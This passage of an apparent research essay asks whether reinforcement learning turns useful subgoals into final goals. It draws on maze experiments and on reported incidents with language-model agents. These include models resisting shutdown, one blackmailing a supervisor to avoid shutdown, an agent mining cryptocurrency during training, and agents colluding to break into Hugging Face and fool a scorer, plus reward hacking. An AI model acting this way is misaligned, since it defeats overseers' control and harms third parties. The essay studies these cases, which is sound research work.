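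Gradient descent doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because it can adjust any connection in a network, including those that represent learned concepts. Once the robot has a concept of a correct delivery, training can strengthen the link between that concept and the robot's choices. Training can also correct the robot's beliefs about its battery, which would remove the reason for valuing a full battery. Ngo's point that the right goal was hard to build in therefore applies much less strongly to AI than to people.

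His other point, that the right goal would have added little, doesn't depend on the genome. If a robot that values full batteries earns almost as much reward as one that values only deliveries, gradient descent would also do little to correct it. The advantage that Samuelson and Swinkels describe could also apply to a network that can't distinguish all the situations it meets. But their model assumes a process that can adjust desires but not beliefs, and it doesn't show whether gradient descent would change a network's desires or its beliefs.

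### One species

Human evolution is a single case of general intelligence, and the anthropic selection effect makes it a poor guide to how often this outcome occurs. There are many more examples of the weaker claim that selection gives limited animals tendencies towards useful means. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that moths fly towards light because they can't judge the benefits of meeting other moths there. But a moth may be following only a heuristic, without any goal. Only the human case shows that desires for intermediate things can persist in a creature that can understand what those desires were for.

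*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws the opposite lesson from the same case. Human intelligence has been an enormous success in terms of genetic fitness. If intelligent species commonly stopped serving fitness, we would expect to find ruins of earlier civilisations, such as cities built by elephants. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, since we know of no other species that came close to building a city. The success of humans is better evidence, but it counts mainly against the idea that a proxy goal must soon lead to disaster. A proxy goal could still fail later, just as a robot that loves full batteries may deliver many parcels before anything goes wrong.

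Pope thinks that learning within a human lifetime tells us more about AI than evolution does. In an earlier version of his post on alignment, Byrnes also notes that the human case can illustrate two ways of developing AGI, which differ in their details. If a lifetime corresponds to a training run, inborn desires correspond to the reward function and no longer count as learned goals. The relevant evidence would then be what people come to want through experience.

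Money is a possible example. Nobody is born wanting it. People learn to want it because it buys things they already enjoy, and some keep accumulating it long after they have more than they could spend. This looks like the fourth step of the argument, but money also brings status and security, which people may want from birth. A rich person who keeps working might value money for its own sake, or might still be getting the rewards that led them to want it.

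## Experiments with small reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can train a small agent in an environment where something helps it get reward, then move the agent to one where that thing no longer helps and see whether the agent still pursues it. A similar test on a rich person would require making money useless to them and watching whether they kept earning it, which nobody can do.

### Keys and chests

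*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) describes an experiment with an agent in a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking into it. If it walks into a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, for example, the agent can open only 3 chests, so it needs every key. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, it can also open only 3 chests, so the other 3 keys are useless.

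The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys in the test mazes before opening the last chest. Occasionally, with chests still unopened, it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Collecting keys is a useful subgoal, because the agent can't open a chest without one. Keys were also scarce in training, so the experiment closely follows the last three steps of the argument. The reward was correct and, unlike in the optimal reward experiments, researchers didn't choose an internal reward for the agent. Ordinary training by gradient descent was enough to produce the behaviour.

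Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. But keys may not have become a final goal. The agent had only trained in mazes where keys were scarce, so its goal might have been only to open chests, and it might have wrongly expected every key to open one. This wouldn't explain why it tried to reach keys it already had, but a simple heuristic of moving towards anything that looks like a key could.

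The paper gives no figure for how often the agent collected surplus keys, but it reports that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. The behaviour was consistent when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points.

The paper's formal definition of goal misgeneralization depends on behaviour, so it doesn't settle whether the keys were a final goal. The definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent is pursuing some reward and one in which it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first explanation makes the path more likely and the agent still earns little of the intended reward.

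Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path came from a goal-directed agent when the path led reliably to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 when the path wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route. They didn't run the calculation on the keys agent, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

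### Coins, corners and colours

The paper's other experiments with trained agents involve accidental correlates. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

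The results were similar in a maze where a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. If the designers wanted it to find lines, the colour only happened to correlate with that goal during training.

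The CoinRun agent also shows that a single agent can contain more than one proxy. It was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and its highest estimates were for positions next to the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right instead, so the critic's outdated estimate of future reward can't fully explain the agent's behavior.

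### When to expect a proxy

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations.
2. Some proxy goes with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it later.

An agent trained without enough diversity tends to memorise sequences of actions and then fail completely when something changes. A wrong goal can earn high reward during training only if there is a proxy that can differ from the intended goal in other situations.

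They consider both conditions easy to meet. Almost every real-world problem requires a diverse training environment, and in their view complex environments are full of proxies and subgoals. They expect an agent to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or because the agent gets feedback on it more often. Keys may have had this second advantage.

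This view supports the argument about AGI training environments, but it doesn't imply that such environments must produce proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues say the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Which goal an agent learns depends mostly on the tendencies of its network and training method. The experiments also don't measure how common proxies are in complex environments, because the researchers put each proxy in the training environments themselves.

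### Shields, trees and partners

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added more cases, some involving useful subgoals. In one, an agent on a grid gets 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. If a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

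The researchers trained one agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. The agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, but it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Collecting shields was a useful subgoal, but the agent had never earned reward for it. The agent still collected some apples, so its learned goal was somewhere between the intended one and a preference for shields at all times.

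In a second case, the agent itself causes a shortage. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left, and it learns continually, without resets. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned more reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly all the trees, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where the trees could disappear permanently, the agent drove them extinct.

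The designers rewarded chopping, so chopping as fast as possible is neither a useful subgoal nor an accidental correlate. The real-world difficulty appeared only after the agent had become competent, so developers who test an agent while it is still weak could miss this kind of difficulty.

The most relevant case for imperfect information is an agent that DeepMind had trained for another purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes and that it didn't know at the start. During training, an expert bot was sometimes present and visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot, which was a useful subgoal because it showed the agent the order without trial and error.

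Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe the penalty it received for each wrong sphere, so it had the evidence it needed to stop following. The designers hadn't rewarded it for following, but they had trained its network to predict where its partner was, which may have given the partner more influence on its behavior.

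Hidden information did lead to a proxy goal here, but the agent learned to rely on one source rather than to seek information. An agent that valued knowing the correct order would have learned from the penalties and started to explore. The usual prediction from the five-step argument is something like curiosity, but training under imperfect information can also produce an attachment to whatever provided the answer.

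Another case looks more like curiosity. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates a sum containing them. The model then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when it had to add 6 and 2, it asked what 6 was, although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values.

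Asking was a useful subgoal in the examples, but asking about 6 is as unnecessary as opening a glass door to see what is behind it. However, the model was not trained with reward on this task. It was continuing a pattern in which every answer followed a question, so the case is weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects goals.

The researchers say they designed many of these examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so most of them can't show how often it happens. The agent that followed its partner is an exception. Shah and colleagues would like someone to test agents by varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many cause the wrong goal to appear.

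### Capture the flag

DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in a much richer environment. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), two teams play for five minutes in a three-dimensional world that is different in every game. To score, a player has to take the other team's flag and carry it home while its own team's flag is safe at base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Each agent sees only what is in front of it and competes with agents that are learning too.

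Agents rewarded only for the result of each game learned nothing, because one result gives very little feedback on thousands of actions. The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward with separate weights for 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each event is either a useful subgoal toward winning or a setback to avoid.

The researchers trained 30 agents at once and regularly compared pairs of them. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network and internal reward. Each weight in the copied reward then had a 5% chance of changing by a fifth, up or down. Over many games, this process selected internal rewards that helped agents win. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players, while agents with a standard, fixed set of rewards for game events stopped improving before they reached that level.

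The weights also changed as the agents improved. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Different proxy rewards were therefore most helpful at different skill levels.

This work extends the optimal reward experiments from small grids to neural networks playing a complex game. An outer process again chose the internal rewards. The tournaments measured how well the agents played but did not test what they would do if tagging opponents stopped helping.

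### Whether complexity breaks the correlation

Rich environments might prevent proxy goals instead of creating them. In a varied enough world, the coin will sometimes be in the middle of the level, and an agent that only runs to the right will miss it. The CoinRun results support this. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, this failure became much less common, and more randomness reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, their agent learned to find coins anywhere, including in places where it had never seen one.

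Not all variety in the levels helps. Training on 100,000 different levels made the agents good at getting past obstacles but did not separate the coin from the end of the level. The mouse needed more variety than the CoinRun agent. When the cheese could appear in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Making an agent better at predicting its environment may even do harm. Ngo describes a policy that plans with two learned models, one of the world and one of what is rewarding. If the model of what is rewarding is wrong, improving the world model helps the policy plan for the wrong goal. For example, a better map of the maze would help the keys agent find more keys that it has no use for.

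*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how much variety an agent needs. Total reward in each level is between 0 and 1. A level is "distinguishing" if some agent that pursues the proxy perfectly there would fall more than $C$ short of the highest possible intended reward. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy perfectly also earns the most intended reward. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are distinguishing.

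Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. An agent pursuing the proxy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. The first theorem follows from this. If

$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

some policy is good enough to pass training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best reward there. For example, suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, $C$ is 0.5, and training accepts a loss of 0.01. A policy can then pass training and lose more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it instead of a better one.

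As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by the agent's regret, the difference between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn in that level. A second program searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so the program will keep placing it there. They prove that if this process comes within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal result, the agent will also be within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward under any mixture of the same levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, but the agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

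### Useful subgoals are harder to separate

The 2% result is for a feature that correlated with the goal by accident, and it may take much more variety in training to stop agents from learning useful subgoals as goals. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo considered adding training examples in which agents with the wrong goals would act differently from agents with the right ones. He thought such examples would be much harder to produce than ordinary training data, and that it is hard to design an environment in which more information leads to lower reward.

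One commentator on Ngo's report distinguished narrow proxy goals from broadly useful ones. An animal that has only seen red fruit may learn to want red things, a narrower goal than the one selection favoured. Seeking influence helps with many more tasks than the one the designers reward, so it would stay useful in varied training, as recharging does.

However, it can be enough that getting the useful thing sometimes takes effort and brings no benefit, even if it never does harm. In the shield experiment, an agent trained in episodes of 100 steps often had no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Shields were never harmful, but collecting them left less time for apples.

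Surplus keys could do the same in the maze, as could glass doors in the door example. The correction might be weak, though. An agent that ignores a misplaced coin loses nearly the whole reward for that level, whereas an agent that collects surplus keys may still open every chest, just later. In the keys experiment, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1%, so a detour of 50 steps before opening any chest would reduce the reward by about 5%.

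If the strength of the correction depends on the average reward lost, surplus keys would have to be much more common than misplaced coins to have the same effect. When coins are misplaced in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores them loses up to 2% of its average reward. The keys agent loses only 5% of its reward in a maze with surplus keys, so about 40% of its mazes would need them for it to lose as much on average. This comparison is rough, and an agent that spent the whole episode chasing keys would lose far more. But it suggests that a natural amount of variety could remove accidental correlates and leave a preference for useful things mostly intact.

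Choosing levels by regret would help if the agent can see everything it needs. Suppose a delivery robot always detours to the charger. When it starts with too little charge, the detour is the best choice and its regret is zero. When it starts with enough, the detour reduces its reward by 0.1, which is its regret. A program that selects high-regret levels would therefore keep starting the robot with enough charge until it stopped taking the detour.

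The method works less well for hidden information. In the door example, a policy made for one particular level could go straight to the prize, even behind a closed door. Compared with that policy, an agent that has to look first has a regret of 0.1. If it looks needlessly at glass doors, its regret there is also 0.1, so regret gives the program no basis for choosing glass doors more often. The agent's worst regret would still be 0.1 if it looked only when necessary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their guarantee has to allow for regret that no single policy can avoid when the agent can't see everything. This allowance can be large enough for a habit of needless looking to survive.

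An agent's own choices also affect how much variety it experiences. A robot that has learned to recharge before leaving will discover that it could have made the delivery without recharging only if it sometimes tries to. Situations that would correct its goal can therefore be rare in its training even if they are common in the simulated town.

### Varying one difficulty at a time

None of these experiments varies only the scarcity of something in training, or only the amount of hidden information, and then measures the goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues changed the ratio of keys to chests between training and testing, but used only one ratio in training. They varied the amount of randomness in training for coins and cheese, but not for keys. The shield experiment comes closer because longer episodes made the danger less constant, but the longer episodes also gave the agent more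 time to practise everything else.

A more direct test could train separate agents in the same mazes, varying the share of mazes with surplus keys from none to all. Researchers would then put every agent in the same test mazes and measure how far it goes out of its way for a useless key. If constant scarcity makes keys a goal, agents should take longer detours the more often keys were scarce in training. If a little variety is enough to correct this, the detours should almost disappear once a few percent of the training mazes have surplus keys.

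To study hidden information, researchers could train agents in mazes that each contain a map, varying only how much of the maze the agent can see without it. They would then test every agent in mazes it can see completely, where the map is useless. An agent that still goes to get the map might have learned to value information, or only maps. To tell which, the researchers could also offer it a new source of useless information, such as a window that shows the same maze from above.

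## Observations of language-model agents

Companies already train language-model agents on tasks with missing files, broken tools and time limits. Some of these agents have gathered information, taken over computers or removed obstacles in ways nobody asked for. They are far more capable than the agents in the maze experiments, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret because several causes could usually explain what an agent did. Nobody has run the equivalent of the maze in which the extra keys are useless.

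### Four explanations

Suppose an agent working on a maths problem breaks into a locked folder. The agent may have learned a proxy goal, valuing access or information for its own sake because opening folders often led to reward in training. It may want a high score and hope to find the answer key. It may simply want to solve the problem as assigned and expect the folder to hold useful notes. Or it may be imitating the many stories and records it has read in which someone in its position breaks in.

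Only a learned proxy goal would support the fourth step of the argument. More than one of the explanations can also be true at once. Reinforcement learning might strengthen a pattern that a model first picked up from text, and an agent might want access mostly for the task and slightly for its own sake. The agent might also have learned a habit of getting past obstacles, with no goal behind it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

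*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. Thirteen leading models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

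Palisade's explanation resembles the argument about training environments. In *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*, Pester quotes Palisade's conjecture that reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems may have rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions exactly. If developers reward only correct answers, a model that gets past an obstacle will score better than one that stops when told to. But Palisade tested finished models from the outside, so it could only guess what their training had rewarded.

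The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

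Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that three leading models stopped resisting when told that they could shut themselves down by continuing to run the command. They also stopped when told that they would be erased and replaced with a more capable system.

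The models' resistance disappeared when the new prompt told them that someone was about to erase them, which suggests that they had mainly treated shutdown as an obstacle to an assigned task. A model that valued its own continued operation should have resisted more, and so should a model imitating science fiction, because the new prompt was closer to those stories.

This doesn't rule out a weaker desire to keep running. Some readers of the DeepMind team's post argued that a model might have such a desire and still let a clear instruction override it. In the door example, a mild desire to look can stay hidden in a similar way. The test also can't distinguish wanting to finish the task from wanting reward, because solving the problems would serve both.

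Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which kept resisting after fairly explicit instructions. Thorstad points out that the remaining resistance came largely from this one model out of thirteen, on a single task where resisting did no significant harm.

Imitation is a more plausible explanation in another experiment he describes. Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails that implied a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The secret and the deadline resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers may continue that plot.

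### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a joint team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a case involving resources from the training of ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. The team trained ROME in closed-off computer environments called sandboxes. Early one morning, a firewall reported that the training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

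The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, consistently when the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the team's processors to mining.

The task prompts did not request these behaviours, and the tasks did not require them, which makes ROME unusually direct evidence of an agent taking more resources than its task needed. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but doesn't identify any goal they served.

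Cryptocurrency mining doesn't fit well with a simple desire for computing power, because it uses up computing power to earn money. An agent that wanted money would have reason to mine, but to support that explanation we would need to know whether it tried to keep or spend what it earned.

It is also unclear how mining could have raised the agent's score. Training might still have reinforced it, since reinforcement learning can strengthen every action in a successful episode, including some that contributed nothing. Mining would then be an accidental correlate of reward, like the green doors in the delivery robot's town. But if training had steadily strengthened mining, the alerts should have become more frequent, and the team saw no clear pattern in their timing.

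Imitation is a plausible explanation for ROME's behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, ROME had trained on roughly 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code, text and recorded agent behaviour. Writers on server security often describe intruders who install mining software, and an agent that can run any command might reproduce what it has read.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident in July 2026 left more evidence. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. Instead, agents left messages for one another on a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face,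 a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

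Many agents had impossible tasks because they could not get the flag by exploiting the specified weakness in their program. In its own technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. But according to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flags alone would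 have earned them a pass.

METR used AI agents to label the reasoning that 100 of the attackers wrote down when they joined, during the busiest hour for joining. One agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
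| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The numbers are rough because METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and what an agent writes may not reveal everything that influenced it. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling and reading, and some of the attackers ran on the same model. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

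Nearly all these agents wanted information, and two thirds wanted resources of some kind. But about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. An agent with a general desire for information would have less reason to focus on how it would be scored.

The agents were trying to pass the test, which is closer to pursuing reward than to simply doing the task as assigned. Their instructions required them to use the specified weakness, but many had concluded that this was impossible, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. However, the instructions mentioned passing and failing, so an agent could want to pass this test because of its instructions, without caring about reward in general.

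METR describes an agent that assigned work to many others and sent some of them to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to attack. When they found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing access to those systems. This resembles the delivery robot that stops recharging when there are no parcels left, and suggests that the agent valued access only as a means. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

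METR found that other agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting to share. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that logs of earlier attempts might be useful even if all the attempts had failed. This is closer to valuing information for its own sake, but an agent that is stuck and has plenty of time left also has good reason to search widely.

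Some agents also limited what they would do to get information. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare, and METR found that ethical doubts seldom stopped agents from taking part.

### What training had rewarded

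METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour. OpenAI had the training records and found that some of the tasks contained accidental difficulties. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the linked documents and tried to break through to the internet. Another agent needed a missing file about proteins and left a note asking whether other agents had it.

Agents sometimes earned reward by getting past such difficulties. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it display a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gained control of the machine, changed the time and received reward. In another task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It reached the hidden original, copied it and also received reward.

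OpenAI searched for this kind of probing in the records of one training run that had contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. The rate of probing had increased over the part of the run it examined.

This is strong evidence that the third step of the argument occurred in the training of a highly capable agent. Some tasks lacked a necessary file or tool, agents could earn reward by working around the problem, and probing became more common. The evidence for the fourth step is weaker, because agents would also probe more if they had simply learned that probing often works.

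The reward was also wrong in some of these episodes. OpenAI did not want the agent to copy the library, so that case is reward hacking, also called specification gaming. The social media case fits the argument more closely, because the agent produced the result its instructions required. But it also received reward for a method its designers would not have approved.

During the July tests, agents were more likely to join the message board or the attack when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned for longer. This fits the idea that they probed because they were stuck. But agents with easy tasks may have finished before they had time to look around, so it is hard to know whether they would have kept looking once they had what they needed.

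OpenAI later measured how readily a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. If the model had a final goal of gaining access, either its surroundings could largely suppress that goal or the model pursued it only in some settings.

Cooperation may be a better candidate for a learned proxy goal than information or resources. OpenAI trains some agents on tasks where they have an official tool for working together, and cooperating helps them complete those tasks. OpenAI believes that the habit of cooperating spread to tasks without the tool. In the training run it studied, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

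In July, agents often helped others with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Shah and colleagues' agent similarly kept following a partner that led it the wrong way. But many of the July agents also received requests from other agents, and may have treated the requests as instructions.

### Budgets and memory

The July agents had limited budgets of different sizes for reasoning and acting. This gives some evidence about the part of the argument that concerns resources, because an agent that valued its remaining budget for its own sake should have tried to keep it even when it had no further use for it.

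Several agents did the opposite. According to METR, the agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Coordinating agents later looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own attempts. In one early experiment, a volunteer tried to restart its computer environment and never reported back. The others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

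One agent hesitated to take part because it still had a very large budget. But it believed it had already lost its chance of passing, since it had seen the flag in a way the scorer would reject. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It valued the budget as a means of passing, and saw little value in it once that chance was gone.

Another agent that believed it had lost its chance was more reluctant, and wrote that its gut told it not to throw away what remained. This may mean it valued the budget for its own sake, but it also sounds like how people write about painful decisions.

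These sacrifices also count against the idea that each agent wanted only its own reward, but only weakly, because an agent that expects to fail loses little by giving up its budget. One agent that still hoped to pass was more careful. It had proposed a way to send information about the scorer back to the board after an agent submitted its work, and it planned to try an ambitious version itself. It then estimated that the plan would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and it withdrew shortly before submitting.

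Limited memory also led agents to acquire resources. OpenAI found that agents in training had written notes into shared storage, often as external memory. Other agents found the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the same storage to collaborate. In July, restarts sometimes set an agent's memory back to an earlier point, and agents seem to have protected their notes by saving copies on the board, which nobody had meant them to use for this purpose.

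### How to tell the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different behaviour if researchers change the situation in the right way:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned goal of gaining information or access | Let the agent finish its task, then leave unneeded files within easy reach | It keeps looking |
| Pursuit of reward | Convince the agent that nobody will score the task | It loses interest in the task and in anything that would help it score |
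| Means to the assigned task | Give the agent everything the task requires | It stops looking |
| Imitation of text | Give the same tasks to the model as it was before reinforcement learning | It behaves this way about as often |

Each test has its own difficulties. Telling an agent that nobody will score it may not be enough, since the July agents firmly believed in a check that did not exist. Looking at the unneeded files has to take very little effort, or a mild desire for information would go undetected.

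The test for imitation requires access to an earlier version of the model, and interpreting the result requires the training records. Suppose a model probes its surroundings in 1% of episodes before reinforcement learning and in 10% afterwards. Imitation alone could explain the 1% but not the increase. Now suppose a quarter of the training tasks have a missing file. The overall rate of 10% could then arise in at least two ways. If the model probes in 37% of the tasks with a missing file and still in 1% of the others, it has learned when probing is useful. If it probes in 10% of both kinds, training has produced something less selective, which could be a goal or a crude habit.

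Someone who sees only the finished model cannot make these comparisons. Palisade could observe that models got round a shutdown, but not whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. METR had about 1,300 records from the July tests, but it did not examine the training runs, and it could not ask new questions of the research model because OpenAI had deactivated the model. OpenAI could examine the training runs, but a rising overall rate of probing does not show whether the agents probed selectively. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

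Even complete training records would not be enough, because agents that probe for different reasons can earn the same reward.

Researchers could instead train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with some files and tools missing for one copy and all of them restored for the other. They would then give both copies new tasks with nothing missing and some irrelevant files easily accessible. If only the copy trained with missing files searched the irrelevant ones, the difficulty in training would have caused that tendency. As in the mazes with maps, researchers could also offer both copies an unfamiliar source of useless information, such as a person willing to answer questions about an unrelated project.
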